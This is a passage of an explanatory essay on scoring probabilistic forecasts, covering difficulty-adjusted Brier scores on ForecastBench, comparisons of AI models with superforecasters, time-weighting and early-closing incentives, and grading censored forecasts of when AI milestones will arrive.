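This is good evidence that correcting for difficulty works better than not correcting for it. The ranking of the three corrections is less certain to hold for real forecasters, because simulated results depend on how the simulation generates difficulty and ability.

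In the real data, the adjustment isn't quite neutral between easy and hard questions. Dominus analysed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and found that the average forecaster did best, relative to the market, when the price was close to 50%. This is because someone who always says 50% matches the market exactly on a question priced at 50%, but can expect to score 0.16 worse than the market on a question accurately priced at 90%. An uninformed forecaster can therefore improve her adjusted score by choosing uncertain questions. Dominus estimated that this effect changed the superforecasters' result by only 0.0006, because their mix of questions was balanced. The mix might be less balanced in a comparison of short-range with long-range questions, and the effect could then be larger.

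### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the institute began publishing its scores as the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score. A perfect forecaster gets 100%, and one who always says 50% gets 50%. The superforecasters' adjusted Brier score at the time, 0.086, became an index of 70.6%. A forecaster who gave 70.6% to everything that happened and 29.4% to everything that didn't would get the same index.

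On 5 March, Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew their claim that the index is strictly proper. In their correction, they calculate that for ten independent events, each with a true probability of 70%, the forecast that maximises the expected index is already very close to 70%. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions. The index also ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score, because the organisers average the Brier scores before taking the square root. Averaging the square roots of the individual question scores would have ranked forecasters by absolute error, which rewards exaggeration.

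Combining groups of questions requires the same care. In April 2026 the superforecasters had an index of 63.9 on dataset questions and 80.3 on market questions. Their overall index was 70.9, the result of averaging the two underlying Brier scores and then converting that average to an index. Averaging the two indexes would have given 72.1. Murphy averages the indexes in his comparisons, and notes that this can change the ranking. For example, a forecaster with Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16 has a worse average score (0.10) than one with 0.09 and 0.10 (0.095), but a better average index (70.0 against 69.2). Averaging an index for short-range questions with one for long-range questions can change the ranking in the same way.

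The choice of scale also affects extrapolations. Fitting a straight line to the models' Brier scores projected that they would catch up with the superforecasters in March 2027. Using the new index for the same forecasts moved that date to May 2027.

### Have AI models caught up with the superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%.

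Those figures are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. The superforecasters had only 57 resolved market questions, so even a fairly large gap could have gone undetected. The institute acknowledged that the confidence intervals overlapped and that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already criticised the comparison in April 2026. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objected that people and models had answered different questions and that most of the resolved ones were short-range. It also noted that superforecasters then led on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. After the July announcement, the company's *Not So Fast* added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their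 forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often.

The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about teams does limit what the benchmark can show about the best human forecasting. The age of the human forecasts matters less on market questions, because a forecast from 2024 can still be compared with the market price from 2024. But the method requires prices in 2024 and 2026 to have been about equally accurate. If markets have improved, beating them by the same margin takes more skill now.

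Good Judgment also complained about copying. Entrants on the main leaderboard receive a market price with each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The adjusted score partly addresses this, because subtracting the market's error gives a copier a score of roughly zero. That zero point isn't visible in the published index. Dominus calculated that, in August 2026, submitting the supplied price unchanged would have earned an index of 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and about a point more than that for Cassi's system.

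Dominus also found that, after correcting for the number of tests, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The analysis describes this as losing to the price that entrants were shown, which overstates the result because the adjusted score uses the price on the due date. The price entrants were shown was ten days older and less accurate (an average Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077).

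### An index that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

The superforecasters' index on market questions was 80.3 in April 2026 and 75.6 in August, a fall of 4.7 points. They hadn't made any new forecasts. The April figure also appears in Good Judgment's critique and in a copy of the leaderboard that Murphy reproduces, while the August figure comes from Dominus. The explanation lies in the average difficulty $\bar{d}$, which the organisers add back after subtracting the difficulty of each question:

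| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' error minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of all market questions | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The first row shows the superforecasters' actual result, an average error of 0.0830 on their own questions, against 0.1003 for the market. This result stayed the same, but the index fell because the average market error across the whole benchmark rose by 37% as more questions from later rounds resolved. Recalculating from the published numbers, by squaring and subtracting, gives the same values.

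Rankings on any given day are unaffected, because everyone gets the same $\bar{d}$. Comparisons between dates are unreliable, and so are ratios, because adding a constant to two errors changes their ratio but not their difference. In its April critique, Good Judgment converted the indexes back to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the best AI's error was about 50% larger. If both forecasters had kept the same margins relative to the market, that figure would have been about 33% with the August value of $\bar{d}$. A skill score computed from adjusted scores would have the same defect.

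Dominus recommends publishing the difference from the market alongside the index. This would be an improvement, because a difference of −0.0173 means the same thing in April and in August. It would also show whether a forecaster beat the market at each lead time.

### The case for refusing a single number

Some people would rather report accuracy separately for each lead time than combine it into one score. The Carla and Dev example is a strong argument for this. Whether a reduction of 0.01 at one month matters more than one of 0.05 at five years depends on what the forecasts are for, and a combined score has an unstated answer built in. The standard ways of splitting a Brier score into parts such as calibration have similar problems. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that these methods generally assume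 repeated forecasts of one kind of event and are hard to apply to mixed topics and time horizons.

A single number can also misrepresent what the grader measured. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but most of the long ones haven't resolved. In the two rounds from late 2025 that Murphy used, the dataset questions had resolved only at seven, 30 and 90 days. The overall score therefore provides very little evidence about forecasting five years out, though readers couldn't tell that from its name.

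Reporting scores separately by lead time doesn't remove the need to adjust for difficulty, because questions with the same lead time are not all equally hard. In Murphy's results, his own system had an overall index of 73.3 and xAI's Grok had 70.5, but Grok had answered only one of the two rounds. On the questions both had answered, the gap was 1.4 points instead of 2.8 and was not statistically significant. Comparing forecasters on shared questions is the cleanest correction when it is possible. Metaculus does this in its contests between professional forecasters and bots, and *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a lead for the professionals in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one lead was not statistically significant.

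The main drawback of separate numbers is noise. On the April leaderboard, the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' index was less than three points wide on 521 dataset forecasts and more than nine points wide on 56 market questions. A five-year category for AI would have far fewer questions than that. Also, anyone choosing between Carla and Dev as an adviser will weigh their short-range and long-range scores somehow, even without a published formula.

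Reports on AI forecasts should by default give short-range and long-range results separately, with the number of questions and the reference's error next to each difference. A grader who needs one ranking can add the differences using weights chosen before the outcomes are known.

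## How should a forecast that is revised many times be scored?

On a three-year question, a forecaster might give an AI milestone a 10% chance at first, 40% after a strong new model comes out, and 95% in the final month. Most graders let each forecast stand until the forecaster replaces it, compute a Brier score for every day, and average the daily scores. The final score depends on how the grader treats the days before the first forecast and how much weight each day gets. This method compares each forecast with the outcome but doesn't check whether the revisions make sense together.

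### Four ways to average, and what waiting gains

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, compare four rules, all of them versions of one formula:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,(q_t - y)^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t}$$

Here $q_t$ is the forecast in effect on day $t$, $y$ is the outcome, $w_t$ is that day's weight, and $T$ is the number of days the question was open.

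- The plain average counts only the days from the forecaster's first forecast onwards, all equally.
- The mean daily Brier score fills each earlier day with the average score of everyone who had a forecast standing that day.
- The ignorance-prior Brier score fills each earlier day with the score for saying 50%.
- The time-weighted Brier score also fills earlier days with the score for saying 50%, but it gives later days more weight. In the linear version, the weight is the number of the day, so day 200 counts twice as much as day 100.

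Suppose a question stays open for three years and gets easier as news arrives. Fay expects a Brier score of 0.24 in the first year, 0.18 in the second and 0.03 in the third. The average forecaster expects 0.22, 0.15 and 0.06. (These numbers are invented.) Fay can start at once or wait until the third year:

| Rule | Starts at once | Waits two years |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.150 | 0.030 |
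| Gaps filled with the crowd's score | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| Gaps filled with the chance score | 0.150 | 0.177 |
| Time-weighted, linear | 0.103 | 0.128 |

Under the plain average, waiting cuts Fay's score by 80%, because she skips the hard years. If the crowd's score is used for the years she skips, she still gains a little by waiting, because the crowd does better than she would in the first two years. A forecaster who expected to beat the crowd would lose by waiting.

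If gaps are filled with the chance score, forecasters who can do better than chance gain nothing by waiting. The same is true of the time-weighted score, but early gaps worsen it less because the first of three years carries a ninth of the total weight. Skipping only that year would worsen Fay's score by 0.0011, compared with 0.0033 under equal weights.

### A simulation and a test on real forecasters

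Schuler and colleagues tested the rules on simulated forecasters whose true ability they knew. In each run, 200 forecasters answered ten questions, each open for 90 days. The questions became easier over time, and some forecasters put off their first forecast. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of 16 combinations of how information arrived and how much forecasters delayed.

On average, every rule that accounted for timing tracked true ability better than the plain average did. These rules differed little, but the linear and square-root versions of the time-weighted score gave more consistent results from run to run. The advantage of time weighting grew when there were more questions or when each question lasted a year.

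Much of this result depends on the assumption that better forecasters start earlier and revise more often. When Schuler and colleagues removed the links between ability and behaviour, the time-weighted scores had no advantage, even over the plain average. The assumption is plausible, but it means that the time-weighted score partly measures promptness, which is taken as a sign of skill.

The real data came from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It had 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions, which stayed open for an average of 112 days. The plain average often rated forecasters' skill differently from the other rules. Its regression coefficients with them, which work much like correlations, ranged from 0.63 to 0.69, while the other rules had coefficients of 0.94 to 1.00 with each other. The coefficient between the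 chance-filled score and the linear time-weighted score was 0.99, so how the grader filled the gaps mattered much more than how they weighted the days.

Schuler and colleagues recommend the linear version mainly because it gave superforecasters the largest advantage. The coefficients below relate membership of a superforecaster team to each score. A more negative coefficient means better scores for superforecasters.

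| Rule | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.56 |
| Gaps filled with the crowd's score | −0.73 |
| Gaps filled with the chance score | −0.78 |
| Time-weighted, square root | −0.82 |
| Time-weighted, linear | −0.85 |

This is weak evidence for the linear version. The organisers had already chosen the superforecasters for their good scores and placed them in elite teams, so a rule that favours them more could simply be rewarding the habits of those teams.

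The well-known finding that probability training and teamwork are associated with better scores held under the plain average, but not under any of the other rules. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and team meetings take time, which delays people's forecasts.

### Is early accuracy worth more?

The time-weighted score ranks someone who is wrong early and right late above someone who is right early and wrong late. Suppose an event happens. Gita gave it 20% during the first half of the question and 90% during the second, while Hal gave it 90% and then 20%. With equal weights, both score 0.325. With linear weights, the second half counts three times as much as the first, so Gita scores 0.17 and Hal 0.48.

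That ranking is not much help to anyone who has to prepare. A government that needs two years to get ready for an AI capability can only use forecasts made in the first year of a three-year question.

Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, three of the four authors, had argued in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (2020) that predicting industry sales to within 1% is better a year before the figure is published than five days before. Their 2020 score already gave late errors more weight, and it filled gaps with the worst possible score. They wanted a forecaster who was wrong from the start to rank above one who was equally wrong but started late, because early forecasts are harder. The 2025 version fills gaps with the chance score instead, which reverses that ranking.

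Schuler and colleagues reply in the 2025 paper that only skill deserves credit. If a question gets easier over time, someone who was right early and wrong late was probably lucky. In the long run, lucky early forecasts will be followed by unlucky ones, so they won't consistently improve decisions. Decision makers also tend to reverse good decisions when later forecasts are worse.

This is a good reply about a single question, but over many questions luck averages out, and a forecaster who keeps beating others at long lead times probably has some skill, which linear weights mostly hide. A simpler way to allow for early days being harder is to subtract a reference forecast's error on the same day. Falling weights are just as proper as rising ones if the grader fixes them in advance, so the grader can choose weights based on when people need the forecasts.

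### Why early closing rewards exaggeration

All four rules go wrong on questions that close as soon as the event happens but otherwise stay open until the deadline. Many questions about AI milestones work this way.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 20% chance of happening and that, if it happens, it will do so halfway through the question. After the halfway point she will know that it isn't coming and will report 0%, so her only real choice is the forecast $q$ for the first half. If the event happens, the question closes and $q$ determines her whole score. If it doesn't, $q$ accounts for only half of the open days, and she has no error on the rest. With equal weights, her expected score is

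$$0.2\,(1-q)^2 + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\,q^2$$

The minimum is at $q = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4)$, or 33%. She expects a score of 0.133 if she reports 33% and 0.144 if she honestly reports 20%. More generally, if she believes $p$ and a "yes" would come after a fraction $s$ of the planned duration, her best report is

$$q^* = \frac{p}{p + s\,(1-p)}$$

The exaggeration helps her only because she can revise her forecast. If she had to keep the same forecast throughout, she would get the same score every day, and her average would equal that score however long the question stayed open. Her best report would then be 20%.

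The fix is to divide by the planned duration instead of the number of days the question was open. If the event happens halfway through, the first half then counts for half of the score, just as it does when the event doesn't happen. The remaining days count as zero for everyone. The expected score becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.2\,(1-q)^2 + 0.8\,q^2\right]$$

This is half of an ordinary expected Brier score, so the best report is again 20%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains the idea by treating each day as a separate question, with a weight the grader must set in advance.

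In an example from the FAQ's April 2024 version, Alex has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. Without the fix, Alex expects a score of +36 (higher is better) from honest forecasts and +68 from reporting 99% at first and 5% afterwards. With the fix, Alex expects +56 from honest forecasts and +48 from the exaggerated ones.

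### The time-weighted score makes it worse

Schuler and colleagues describe the time-weighted score as strictly proper. That is true when the closing date is fixed, but their formula divides by the total weight of the days on which people could forecast, and early closing changes that total. With linear weights, the first half of a question has all the weight if the event happens halfway through, but only a quarter of the weight if it doesn't happen. The forecaster who believes 20% now minimises

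$$0.2\,(1-q)^2 + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{4}\,q^2$$

Her best report is 50%. The same calculation for each set of weights gives:

| Weights | Best report, dividing by open days | Best report, dividing by planned duration |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 20% |
| Square root | 41% | 20% |
| Linear | 50% | 20% |

The more weight a rule gives to late days, the more it rewards early exaggeration. Dividing by the total weight of all the planned days removes this incentive for each of these rules.

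The distortion may also have affected the tournament data. One question asked whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012, and it could have closed early if he had lost power. Merkle and Hartman explain that the tournament collected daily forecasts on such questions until the event happened or the deadline passed, then averaged the scores over the days the question was open. Some of the advantage that linear weights gave superforecasters could therefore have come from high early forecasts on questions that closed early.

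### What Sempere and Lawsen found, and what has changed

In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen identified the early-closing problem at Good Judgment Open. The site multiplied a forecaster's average score by a participation rate, the share of days on which they had a forecast standing. If a question planned for 100 days closed after ten, a forecaster with a forecast standing on all ten got credit for 100% participation instead of 10%.

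In their main example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. The best report for the first two weeks is 74%. In an extreme case, with a 1% chance on the first day of a two-year question, they calculate a best report of 99.86%. They seem to have entered 100% in their formula instead of 1%. The correct answer is about 88%, which is still far above the actual 1% chance.

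Forecasters don't have to do this deliberately. People who happen to start too high will rise in the rankings, and others may learn from their scores to do the same. Sempere and Lawsen cite a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's early forecasts looked too high, though one example isn't enough to show that the scoring rule was responsible.

They also suspected that the rule had overstated the benefit of extremizing, which means pushing a crowd's combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. If an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question and no chance afterwards, reporting 75% instead of 60% improves the flawed score from 0.168 to 0.150 but worsens an ordinary Brier score from 0.24 to 0.26. They guessed that the effect on published results was small.

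Good Judgment said that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during the IARPA tournament, but that other participants had voted against fixing it. The company's private platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule.

It is unclear whether the public site still has the problem. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023, describes a participation rate based on "possible days" but does not specify whether those are planned days or open days. It also states that questions about events "before" or "by" a date generally close once the event happens. The main score subtracts the crowd's median score on each active day, so waiting has the same effect as receiving the median score on the days without a forecast. Someone who expects to do worse than the median therefore still gains by waiting.

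Metaculus had dealt with early closing years before. Its *New scoring system* (2016) announced time-averaged scores that rewarded early forecasts and fixed "a concern with how early resolutions are treated". Metaculus noted the drawback that last-minute forecasts now had very little effect. Sempere and Lawsen confirmed that Metaculus counted the planned duration correctly, so the early-closing distortion can't explain the excessive forecasts that Hoga and Lehmann found there, although impatience could. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster on another site who expected many points if a question resolved "yes", and didn't expect to care about his score by the time it could resolve "no", about five years later.

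Some criticisms of Metaculus were about points and prizes. A top-50 forecaster on the site thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community's median on every question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* described a similar objection, that guessing for a second on each of a thousand questions earned more points than researching one question for an hour. In a simulated tournament with five questions and prizes for the top three, a perfect forecaster won a prize 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time after distorting two of them. With about ten questions, the incentive to distort a single forecast had mostly disappeared.

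Metaculus has since changed both systems. It stopped using points as its main score in late 2023. In March 2024 it began dividing tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, with nothing for negative totals. Metaculus' current *Scores FAQ* calls this "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. In a small tournament, squaring still favours risk. A guaranteed total of 10 earns 100 shares of the prize pool, while an even chance of 0 or 20 earns 200 on average. To discourage copying, Metaculus now hides the community's forecast at first on many tournament questions.

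Metaculus still averages scores over a question's planned duration and gives a score of zero for days before someone's first forecast. On the baseline score, anyone who can forecast better than chance should therefore start early. On the peer score, people who expect to do worse than the other forecasters still gain by waiting.

### Scoring fixed dates instead

Averaging over the planned duration is a problem for AI questions because the events that surprised people most by arriving early would hardly affect the rankings. If a milestone arrives three months into a three-year question, everyone's error gets only a twelfth of its usual weight. A forecaster who gave that milestone 2% throughout would score 0.08 instead of 0.96.

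A grader who wants to compare lead times can score only the forecasts that stood at a few fixed times before the deadline, such as three years, one year and one month. Metaculus similarly bases its "spot" scores on the forecast standing at one moment, usually when the site reveals the community's forecast. A forecast graded this way gets a full Brier score even if the question closes soon afterwards.

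The grader should average the scores for each date across questions, rather than first averaging them within each question. Averaging within questions first would give extra weight to the first forecast on a question that closes early, because that question has fewer dates, and forecasters would again have an incentive to exaggerate. Forecasters might also update only on the dates that count, but the grader could prevent this by choosing the dates at random and keeping them secret until the question closes.

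## How can a forecast of an arrival date be scored before the event has happened?

Most forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone are still open, but we can start grading them now. If someone gave a median of 2045 in 2020, we don't have to wait until 2045 to begin, because every year that passes without the milestone counts a little against people who expected it early.

Statisticians call an arrival date right-censored when they know only that the event had not happened by the date of grading. The classic example is a medical trial in which some patients survive to the end, so their doctors know only that they were alive when it ended. Leaving these patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is, and leaving out unreached milestones biases a forecaster's record in a similar way.

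### Two rules that work without an arrival

Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology have the same problem when forecasting floods. Their forecasts look 168 hours ahead, and the river usually stays below flood level throughout. They describe two proper scoring methods, which they call threshold-weighted scores, for grading a date distribution on a fixed date.

Let $F(s)$ be the stated probability that the event happens by date $s$, let $t$ be the date on which it does happen, and let $\tau$ be the grading date. The first rule is the CRPS with the integral stopped at the grading date:

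$$\text{Truncated CRPS} = \int_0^{\tau} \big(\mathbf{1}\{t \le s\} - F(s)\big)^2 \, ds$$

The second is a log score with two cases, where $f(t)$ is the probability density that the forecaster gave to the actual date:

$$\text{Log} = -\ln f(t) \ \text{ if the event has happened}, \qquad -\ln\big(1 - F(\tau)\big) \ \text{ if it has not}$$

Both rules can score a forecast before the event has happened because they treat "not yet" as an outcome. A forecast in whole years, graded after five, has six possible outcomes: arrival in each of the five years, and "later". The second rule is the ordinary log score on those six outcomes. The truncated CRPS adds up Brier scores for questions of the form "will it have happened by this date?", all of which have answers by the grading date.

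Suppose forecaster A thinks that a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each year, if it hasn't arrived already, and B thinks the chance is 2%. After five years without it, the log score depends on the probability each gave to "not yet", which is $0.9^5$ or 59% for A and $0.98^5$ or 90% for B. If the milestone instead arrives in year three, A had given that year $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 8.1%, and B had given it 1.9%. For the truncated CRPS, it is enough here to add up the Brier scores at the end of each year:

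| | A (10% a year) | B (2% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, no arrival in five years | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Log score, arrival in year three | 2.51 | 3.95 |
| Truncated CRPS, no arrival in five years | 0.41 years | 0.02 years |
| Truncated CRPS, arrival in year three | 1.36 years | 2.56 years |

Neither rule uses what A and B said about dates after year five. This helps when a forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive, because both rules can still grade the forecast for the years before the grading date. But two people who agree about the next five years and disagree completely about the following fifty will get the same score.

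The grader also has to fix the grading date in advance. If she stopped adding up Brier scores when the milestone arrived, forecaster A would do best to report 10% at the end of every year, instead of 10%, 19%, 27% and so on, because each year's score would count only if the milestone hadn't arrived in an earlier year. The log score doesn't have this problem, because it adds nothing after the arrival.

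### Why a quiet period says little

After five years without the event, B has the better score under both rules, but this is weak evidence that B is right. The gap of 0.43 in log score means B gave "not yet" about 1.5 times the probability that A did. Someone who first thought A and B equally likely to be right should now give B a probability of about 60%.

Even if A's 10% a year is exactly correct, there is a 59% chance that the milestone won't arrive within five years, which would leave B ahead. The scoring rule is still fair to A, because A gains much more if the milestone arrives than B gains if it doesn't. If A is right, A's log score will be better than B's by about 0.35 on average.

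An arrival in year three favours A by a factor of 4.2. It would take 27 quiet years for those years alone to favour B by a factor of ten. A grader can reach that factor sooner by scoring more milestones. If A and B had made the same forecasts for ten unrelated milestones and none had arrived after five years, the factor in favour of B would be about 70. But AI milestones are rarely unrelated, because one new method can produce several at once and one obstacle can delay them all.

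Taggart and colleagues analysed 665 sets of flood forecasts, and in over 81% of them the river didn't reach even the minor flood level in the time covered. The truncated CRPS still separated two forecasting systems, with average scores of 3.29 and 3.74 hours. If the systems had been equally good, a difference that large would have arisen by chance only about 3% of the time. This comparison relied on hundreds of repeated forecasts, which nobody has for a single AI milestone.

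### Grading only what has happened

Grading only the milestones that have already arrived, whose dates are known, changes what a forecaster should report. If a log score counted only when the milestone arrived within five years, A's best report would be her probabilities for each year assuming that it does. These fall from 24% for the first year to 16% for the fifth and add up to 100%. B's would fall from 21% to 19%. The score would barely reflect their real disagreement, which is about how likely the milestone is to arrive within five years at all.

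The simulation by Taggart and colleagues shows how far this can mislead. Each of the 10,000 products has a lifetime made up of three random stretches, which last three months, two months and one month on average. The simulated forecasters differ in what they know and in how they use it:

- Hannah knows the first two stretches and forecasts the last one correctly.
- Penny knows the same but thinks that the last stretch will be half as long as it is on average.
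- Omar also knows the same but thinks that it will be three times as long.
- Muli knows only the first stretch and forecasts the rest correctly.

Hannah should come first under any sound rule. These are the average scores, where lower is better:

| Method | Hannah | Penny | Omar | Muli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS on failures in the first four months only | 0.315 | **0.237** | 1.127 | 0.841 |
| Truncated CRPS at 6 months | **0.232** | 0.275 | 0.380 | 0.440 |
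| Truncated CRPS at 12 months | **0.479** | 0.558 | 0.943 | 0.920 |
| Log score at 6 months | **0.546** | 0.711 | 0.786 | 1.140 |
| Log score at 12 months | **0.969** | 1.260 | 1.397 | 1.827 |

About 21% of the products had failed by four months. A disproportionate number of these failed sooner than anyone had reason to expect, so Penny, who always predicts failure too early, scores best on them. Hannah ranks first under both valid rules at both grading dates.

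A scoring rule can include the unfinished cases and still reward a forecaster for misreporting her beliefs. One rule from the survival-analysis literature uses the full CRPS for events that have happened and the truncated CRPS for the others. Taggart and colleagues applied it after two months, and it also put Penny ahead, 0.005 to 0.007. Under this rule, placing probability long after the grading date worsens a forecaster's score if the event happens before that date but has no effect otherwise. She can therefore improve her expected score by moving that probability to earlier dates.

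### How the grading date can change the ranking

Omar and Muli swap places in the table between 6 and 12 months, although neither has changed a forecast. Omar has the better truncated CRPS at 6 months (0.380 against Muli's 0.440), and Muli has the better one at 12 months (0.920 against Omar's 0.943).

Omar knows more than Muli, which helps most with early failures, but he overestimates how long products will last, which hurts him more at later dates. When Taggart and colleagues calculated a separate Brier score for each date, Omar scored better up to about six and a half months, and Muli scored better from seven months on. Grading at 6 months therefore counts only dates on which Omar scores better.

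So a ranking of AI forecasters made in 2027 could reverse by 2032, even if everything in it was correct. Here the log score puts Omar ahead of Muli both times, but that doesn't make it the better guide for someone planning around month ten. Publishing the Brier score for each date alongside the total would let readers look up the dates they care about.

### Medians can be scored, but means cannot

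Many surveys publish a single year instead of a distribution. Taggart and colleagues prove that a median can still be scored before the event has happened, and so can any other quantile, such as the year by which a forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival. Let $x$ be the stated year and $\alpha$ the probability that goes with it (0.5 for a median). If either $x$ or the arrival date $t$ is later than the grading date, the grader replaces it with the grading date. The score is then

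$$\text{Loss} = \alpha \max(t - x,\ 0) + (1-\alpha)\max(x - t,\ 0)$$

The first term penalises a stated year that was too early, and the second penalises one that was too late. For a median, the loss is half the absolute error. An interval can be scored by adding the losses for its two ends, if both are quantiles.

No scoring rule that can be applied before the event has happened will always give forecasters their best expected score for reporting their true mean arrival date. Suppose Ines gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving in year two and a 20% chance of arriving in year 12, so her mean is year four. Jon agrees about year two but gives his other 20% to year 32, so his mean is year eight. A grader who checks after ten years will see either an arrival in year two or no arrival, and Ines and Jon give those two results the same probabilities. The same report is therefore best for both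 of them, and it can't be both four and eight. Their medians are both year two, so this problem doesn't arise for medians.

Scores for medians can be valid and still be nearly useless for comparing forecasts. A's median is year seven and B's is year 35. At the end of year five, the grader moves both medians back to year five, so A and B tie whether or not the milestone has arrived. The years by which they give a 10% chance of arrival are more informative, because A's is year one and B's is year six. If the milestone hasn't arrived after five years, A's loss is 0.4 and B's is zero. If it arrived in year three, A's loss is 0.2 and B's is 1.8.

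In the simulation, too, when Taggart and colleagues scored 90% quantiles at 6 months, Muli and a forecaster who knew only the overall distribution tied in about 97% of cases. It took 500,000 cases instead of 10,000 to show reliably that Muli was better.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers are the ones that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. They ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, lists the year in which the combined answers reached 50%:

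| Survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

All four forecast years are still in the future, so in 2026 the valid rule gives all four surveys a loss of zero. A forecast of 2500 would also get zero. Unless the milestone arrives first, the rule can't distinguish between any of the surveys until after 2042. The surveys collect more than a median, and publishing the 10% years as prominently as the 50% years would let people grade them decades sooner.

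### How the 2016 survey did

The 2016 survey also asked about tasks that seemed much closer, and some of those forecasts can already be graded. Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three collaborators gave each participant a random subset of the questions (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). The survey covered 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. For each task they were asked about, respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the task being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of choosing to.

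Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, graded the median answers in February 2023, 6.5 years after the survey. He subtracted a year because of the definition of feasible, so he looked up the probability the experts had given each task at 5.5 years. He judged that AI had publicly achieved 10 of the tasks, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. He estimated that the experts had expected about 9.

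Their average Brier score was 0.21. This result doesn't have the bias that put Penny first, because Levermore graded all 32 tasks and counted the other 22 as "not yet". The score is in effect a slice of the truncated CRPS at a single date.

The survey gave only three points for each task, so Levermore had to fill in the rest. He rounded down to the nearest stated probability. If the experts gave a task 10% at three years and 50% at ten years, he counted it as 10% at 5.5 years. (According to his notes, he rounded anything below 10% up to 10%.) He thought this treated the experts unfairly.

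Joining the points in Levermore's table with straight lines barely changes the experts' own score, giving 0.22 instead of 0.21. They do better on tasks like writing Python code, where their forecast rises from 10% to 24%, but worse on beating people at the video game Angry Birds, which AI hadn't done and where their forecast rises from 50% to 80%.

The rounding matters more for a comparison that Levermore made to test whether the experts had the overall pace right. He moved all their dates later or sooner by a factor of 1.5 and scored the results:

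| Version of the forecasts | Levermore's score | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| All dates 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| All dates 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The straight lines start at 0% on the day of the survey and stay at 90% after the last stated year. Levermore's summary gives 0.26 for the later version. The experts' own dates still score best, but by a much smaller margin.

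### Objections to the 2016 result

As with the Metaculus questions, the base rate is harder to beat than always saying 50%. Ten of the 32 tasks had been achieved, so someone who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.215. The experts scored 0.2125 before rounding. They deserve credit for expecting about the right number of achievements, but there is much less evidence that they knew which tasks would be achieved.

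Levermore tested this by randomly shuffling the experts' forecasts among the tasks once, which gave a score of 0.31. That is worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles of the rounded forecasts. About one in nine of those shuffles would have scored at least as well as the experts did.

A few rulings also strongly affect the score. Levermore originally published a score of 0.19. Two days later, after reading comments on the post, he reversed his rulings on two tasks, deciding that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players and that it could explain its own moves in a game. The StarCraft ruling made no difference, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The whole change in the score came from the other task, which the experts had given a 10% chance.

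A few months after ChatGPT's release, Levermore also ruled that AI could not yet write a history essay that would get high marks in high school, which surprised several readers. One of them gave a ChatGPT essay to a history teacher, who marked it five out of nine. Levermore later said he thought GPT-4 met the standard, but he left the ruling unchanged. Counting the essay as achieved would raise the experts' score to 0.24, which is worse than the 0.226 they would have got by giving every task a 34% chance, the new base rate. Other people doubted two of the successes, sorting long lists and writing Python code, because the survey had limited what the system could be given.

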